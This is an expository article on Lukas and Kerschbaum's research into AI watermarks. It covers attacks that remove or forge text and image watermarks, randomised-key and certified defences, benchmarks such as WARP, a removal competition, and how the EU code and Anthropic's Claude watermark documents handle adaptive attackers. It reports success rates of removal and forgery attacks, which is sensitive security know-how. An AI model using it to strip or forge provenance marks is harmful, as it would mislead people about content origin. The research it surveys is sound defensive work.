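Kerschbaum and Lukas had published the code for all the PTW experiments in 2023, including the attacks, reasoning that nobody was known to be using such watermarks. The toolbox from the 2022 comparison was public too. Withholding the code in 2024 was the exception, and nothing in the papers shows who wanted to do so. Kerschbaum's absence from the second paper therefore doesn't necessarily explain the change.

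### What Lukas says about watermarks

In MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), Lukas compares the usual tests to trying out a new lock only on people who don't know how locks work. But he also says, "Watermarks aren't useless; they're just immature," and points out that cryptographers did not abandon encryption when somebody broke the first cipher.

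In a talk at Meta's AI laboratory that September, *Adaptively Robust and Forgery-Resistant Watermarking*, Lukas (2025) asked under what assumptions a watermark can be robust. Other researchers had already proved that, under certain conditions, no watermark can withstand every attack. In his slides, he proposed counting an attack as successful only if the unmarked result is better than anything the attacker could have made with an open model. This is a sensible addition, because a customer who strips the watermark from an essay but ends up with one no better than an open model would have written has gained nothing by using the marked service.

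As defences, he suggested marking the meaning of whole passages instead of individual tokens, and designing watermarks from the start to resist tuned attackers. He had no results for these ideas, but he did have some on forgery.

### Forgery and randomised keys

A forger might add a company's watermark to a hateful text so that the company gets the blame. The forger could do this by collecting thousands of the company's watermarked answers and imitating whatever pattern they share.

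Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, try to disrupt that pattern. The provider keeps several keys and picks one at random to watermark each answer. The detector tries every key and accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one key's mark. A forger who learns from answers marked with different keys tends to reproduce more than one mark, which lets the detector identify the forgery.

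If a forged text triggers each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it triggers exactly one is:

r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1)

With four keys, the chance of triggering exactly one is highest when p is 0.25, at about 42 per cent. A forger who meets these assumptions cannot do better than that, however many answers they collect. A more thorough imitation does worse, with the chance falling below 3 per cent if p rises to 0.8. The guarantee is weak, because adding keys never brings the maximum below about 37 per cent.

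The measured results were better than the guarantee. With four keys, the success rate of one type of forgery fell from 64–87 per cent to 15–26 per cent, and that of another fell from 74–82 per cent to 1–6 per cent. The paper's abstract contrasts 87 per cent with 1 per cent, but those figures come from different tests. The drawback was small, as the detector missed about 3 per cent of genuine texts.

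The defence depends on the forger being unable to tell which key produced each answer. When Aremu and colleagues gave the forger examples labelled by key, the forger's success rate rose to as much as 65 per cent. Forgers who had to sort the answers without labels still reached 62 per cent against one watermark and 45 per cent against another. Companies would therefore need watermarks whose keys are hard to tell apart, as well as more keys.

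In a preliminary test on pictures marked with Tree-Ring, using four keys cut the success rate of forgery from 100 to 2 per cent. Multiple keys do not protect against known attacks that forge this mark from a single picture, since one picture contains only one key. They also do not help if somebody inserts a "not" into a genuine answer. Randomised keys do not make the watermark harder to remove either. A strong paraphraser evaded detection about nine times in ten, whether the provider used one key or four.

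Lukas listed this paper and *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, which is about keys shared by several parties, as submitted in December 2025. It is unclear whether either has since been accepted. *Mask Image Watermarking*, about marks that can cover just part of a picture, had appeared at the NeurIPS conference by then. Lukas has also continued to work on attacks against watermarks. Michigan State University lists *RAVEN*, a paper by Fahad Shamshad, Lukas and Karthik Nandakumar on erasing invisible marks from images, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

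## Traces of the work in other researchers' evaluations

Researchers can use others' security work by running its attacks on their own designs, adopting its assumptions about the attacker, or giving its results as the reason for building something new. Just listing it as a reference shows little more than that they knew of it. The best-documented use of the Waterloo group's work goes back to 2019, when Lukas had just arrived and was third author on the group's attack on backdoor watermarks.

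### A guarantee in answer to an attack

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) wanted to end a cycle in which each new model watermark lasted until somebody found a better attack. As evidence, they cited the 2019 attack by Shafieinejad, Lukas, Kerschbaum and others, along with similar results from another group. They also cited Wang and Kerschbaum's attack on the first watermark hidden in a network's weights.

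Their answer was a watermark with a mathematical guarantee. The owner trains a classifier to give set answers to some secret pictures, as in other backdoor schemes. To check a suspected copy, the owner duplicates it many times, adds random noise to the weights of each duplicate, and counts how many of the set answers each one gives. The median count decides the matter. If a thief has moved the weights by less than a distance ε, then:

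median after the attack ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of the counts before the attack

Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, the owner looks for the count that 16 per cent of the noisy copies fell below before the theft, because Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If that count was 70 out of 100, the median cannot drop below 70, whatever changes the thief makes within distance ε. If ε is twice σ, the share falls to about 2 per cent, and the guaranteed count is lower.

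Lukas's thesis defines robustness as a condition on every possible attack. The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues covers every attack, but only within a limited distance. They concede that a thief who stays within that distance is not completely realistic, but argue that a watermark must resist this thief before it can resist a more capable one.

The guarantee does not cover a thief who trains a new model from scratch on the marked model's answers. The 2019 study also used that attack, so the new watermark addresses only some of the study's attacks. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they credit Lukas's fingerprint with resisting such retraining, though it requires training dozens of models. Checking their guarantee also requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief is unlikely to hand over.

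They then ran the 2019 study's other attack, which alters a stolen model, and found that their watermark resisted removal better than earlier ones. They therefore used the group's work both to motivate the design and to test it. But the other group's results also gave them the same reason to want a guarantee, and they took the noise technique from research on classifiers that resist altered pictures.

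### Benchmarks for image watermarks

The group's later work on images is less visible in other researchers' evaluations. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks on image watermarks, lists the group's 2023 image study in its references. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues built a larger benchmark in *WARP* (2026), with 32 watermarks and 34 ways of removing them. They started with 1,000 pictures from each of two collections and processed more than 2.8 million images.

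No watermark withstood every test. Watermarks added to finished pictures did worst when another AI model regenerated the picture, but some built into the generation process held up much better.

Abud and colleagues cite the 2023 study once, in a list of three papers on attacks that use optimisation. They also criticise earlier benchmarks for ignoring adaptive removal. The Waterloo group had been making a similar point since 2021, but Abud and colleagues cite three other papers there. The four removal attacks they name as representative also come from other groups.

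Abud and colleagues may have left out the Waterloo group's image attacks partly because the group withheld the code. They ran most of the watermarks using the designers' public code, and a benchmark of this size would be hard to build any other way. Anyone who wanted to include the attacks would have had to ask for the code or write it themselves.

*WARP* does fully test one piece of Lukas's work, but as a defence: *Mask Image Watermarking*, which he co-authored in 2025, is one of its 32 watermarks. It is among the recent designs that combine faint marks with good robustness, and one of the few that still work when a picture is rotated. Other researchers have put his work to practical use in this case, although he was neither first nor last author and the paper is not about his adaptive attacks.

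*WARP* also follows some of the advice in the group's 2022 comparison of model watermarks, without crediting it. The group had told designers to explain how they set the decision threshold, and Abud and colleagues do so. They use a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times stricter than the 1 per cent in the group's image study. The group had measured chance matches on unmarked models, whereas Abud and colleagues treat each bit read from an unmarked picture as a coin toss and calculate the threshold from the message length. They checked this calculation for one watermark against 100,000 unmarked pictures and found only slight differences at false positive rates of 1 per cent or less.

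On their assumption, a detector for a 30-bit message must read at least 26 bits correctly, which allows four errors, or 13 per cent. For a 256-bit message, the threshold is 159 bits, which allows 97 errors, or 38 per cent. An attack that flips a quarter of the bits would therefore usually prevent detection of the short message but not the long one. The detection rate for HiDDeN, a 30-bit scheme, fell from 82 per cent at a false positive rate of 10 per cent to 1 per cent at a false positive rate of one in a hundred million.

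The Waterloo guidelines call for this sort of detail, but Abud and colleagues cite earlier papers on image watermarks for the calculation. The two groups' agreement on good practice is not evidence that one learned it from the other.

### Who asked for adaptive tests first

The idea of testing a defence against someone who has studied it is much older than AI watermarks. A well-known example in machine learning is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks for each of ten published methods of detecting pictures altered to fool a classifier. They defeated all ten.

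Others had also asked for the same treatment of model watermarks before the Waterloo group did. In June 2021, two months before the preprint of the group's comparison, Suyoung Lee of KAIST in South Korea and four co-authors published *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. They criticized designers for trying too few of the known attacks in earlier tests and overlooking attackers who adapt.

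Lee and colleagues distinguish adaptive from non-adaptive attackers in almost the same terms as the Waterloo group. Both attackers lack the training data but have half of a separate test collection.

Lee and colleagues tested eleven schemes, the same number as the Waterloo group. Both groups tested at least three of the same schemes: Adi's, Jia's and Deepsigns. Every scheme failed against at least two of six existing attacks, and three new adaptive attacks together broke all eleven. Like the Waterloo group, Lee and colleagues ended with guidelines for future tests and promised to release their code.

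Two months would have been very little time for the Waterloo group to plan and run its experiments in response, so the two projects probably developed in parallel. Lee and colleagues published the explicit demand first, but Wang and Kerschbaum had already designed an attack around one particular watermark at Waterloo in 2019. The Waterloo comparison was also broader, covering marks in the weights and a much larger set of attacks, but it did not introduce the adaptive attacker to the field.

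The group's more distinctive contribution to testing image watermarks was to tune attacks by computer against practice keys, but it was not alone in this. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, by Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, is one of the two papers that *WARP* lists beside the 2023 study, and it appeared within weeks of that study. A later researcher who tunes an attack on an image watermark could have got the general idea from either paper.

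In *ResGuard*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) study informed attackers but cite nothing by Kerschbaum or Lukas. Their attacker has seen both the original and the watermarked version of some pictures, a scenario they trace to work on watermark security from 2004 and 2007. With one such pair, the attacker cut the share of message bits that the detector read correctly to about 60 per cent on average across five watermarks, where guessing would give 50. After the researchers changed how the five watermarks were trained, the share rose to 99.8 per cent.

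That is a large improvement, but the new training includes a simulation of the attack that Wang and colleagues then use in the test. They do not try an attacker who knows about the new training and looks for a way around it, a step that Kerschbaum and Lukas consider essential. By the Waterloo group's standard, ResGuard has therefore passed a test against one informed attack but has not yet been tested against an adaptive one.

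Lukas has also drawn on other researchers' work on text watermarks. His 2025 study of paraphrasing attacks, with Diaa and Aremu, used a benchmark from *Mark My Words*, which Julien Piet and colleagues had published in 2023. One of Piet's co-authors was Wagner, who had helped to defeat the ten detectors in 2017 and had been using adaptive attacks for longer than Lukas.

### The removal competition

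One weakness of Lukas's published attacks is that he and his co-authors chose the watermarks and ran the tests themselves. In *Erasing the Invisible*, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the organisers supplied the watermarked pictures and scored the entrants' submissions. Most of the organisers were at the University of Maryland, and several had been involved in *WAVES*.

The competition had a "beige-box" track, in which entrants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used, and a "black-box" track, in which they did not. The score combined how well the detector could still find the watermark with how much the picture had deteriorated, so an entrant could not win by ruining the picture to remove the watermark.

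Lukas, Fahad Shamshad and four others won first place. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), they report removing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with negligible damage to the pictures. Abud and colleagues cite this entry when they discuss how easily some watermarks can be removed, so the competition was a second way for Lukas's work at MBZUAI to be cited in the benchmark literature.

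The result is good evidence that Lukas and his new colleagues can remove watermarks chosen by someone else, but weaker evidence that the earlier work influenced the organisers. The two tracks match the distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive attackers, but by 2024 the organisers could have found that distinction in many places, including the paper by Lee and colleagues.

### Another Waterloo study

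Press coverage can easily credit Kerschbaum and Lukas with a result by other researchers at the same university. In July 2025 the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* announced research showing that an attacker can remove any AI image watermark without knowing its design, or even whether the picture has one. Andre Kassis, a doctoral student in computer science, was the lead author of the study, *UnMarker*, with Urs Hengartner as his co-author.

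Lukas and colleagues also studied an adaptive attacker, whereas Kassis and Hengartner's is non-adaptive. Success by a non-adaptive attacker is in one way more worrying, because it takes less knowledge. But the university's word "any" is stronger than experiments can support, since they can show only that an attack removes every watermark it has been tried on, not every watermark that somebody might design.

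### Watermarks in commercial use

Watermark tests began to matter to more people in 2026, when the EU's AI Act started to require providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code that helps companies comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, and Bergmann names OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI among them. He also reports that Google has been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024.

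The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for tests against hostile behaviour, including attempts to copy, remove or modify a mark. But its measures on robustness and testing do not mention an attacker who knows the watermarking method, and they do not cite the Waterloo group. Each provider decides which threats are plausible. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, providers test against internal ones and industry practice. Bringing in independent experts to attack the watermark is optional.

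This arrangement allows the selective self-testing that the group criticised in 2021. A provider could report good results under the code without testing its watermark against an adaptive attacker. The regulators who review those results may ask for more.

The code's measure of resistance to hostile behaviour is also odd. Providers are to check whether their system can detect when somebody has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. This test suits forgery, which Lukas has studied since his move to Abu Dhabi, better than removal, because a detector can't distinguish a text that has completely lost its watermark from one that never had one.

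The European Commission's code elsewhere lists paraphrasing among the "typical processing operations" that a mark should survive as far as technically feasible. By that classification, the attack in Lukas's 2025 text study is an extreme form of routine processing. The important question is then how much survival is feasible, for which the code gives no figure.

Anthropic's public documents can be compared with these requirements. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 14 August 2026) explains that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. A secret key and the preceding few words determine which of several suitable words the model picks. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the text's content, creativity or readability.

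It gives no test results on removal, but says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, while a rewrite that replaces every word will. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds paraphrasing and translation to the reasons a detector might miss Claude's text. Neither document reports a detection rate, a false positive rate or a test against an adaptive attacker, and neither cites Kerschbaum or Lukas. Anthropic may have run such tests without publishing them.

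Anthropic also suggests that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrites it, but in the study by Diaa, Aremu and Lukas another language model did the rewriting in bulk, and the result was as much a product of AI as the original. Their main test used watermarks that, like Claude's, work through the choice of individual words, so it would be an obvious kind of test to run on Claude's too. Their figures do not show how Claude's watermark would do, since the result could depend on the details of the method and the length of the text.

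Kerschbaum said in 2023 that somebody has to decide who may test content for a watermark. For now, Anthropic has decided to offer its text detector only to regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations, and it plans to widen access over time. The restriction makes it harder for attackers to check whether their attacks worked, though attackers in the group's image study succeeded without such a check.
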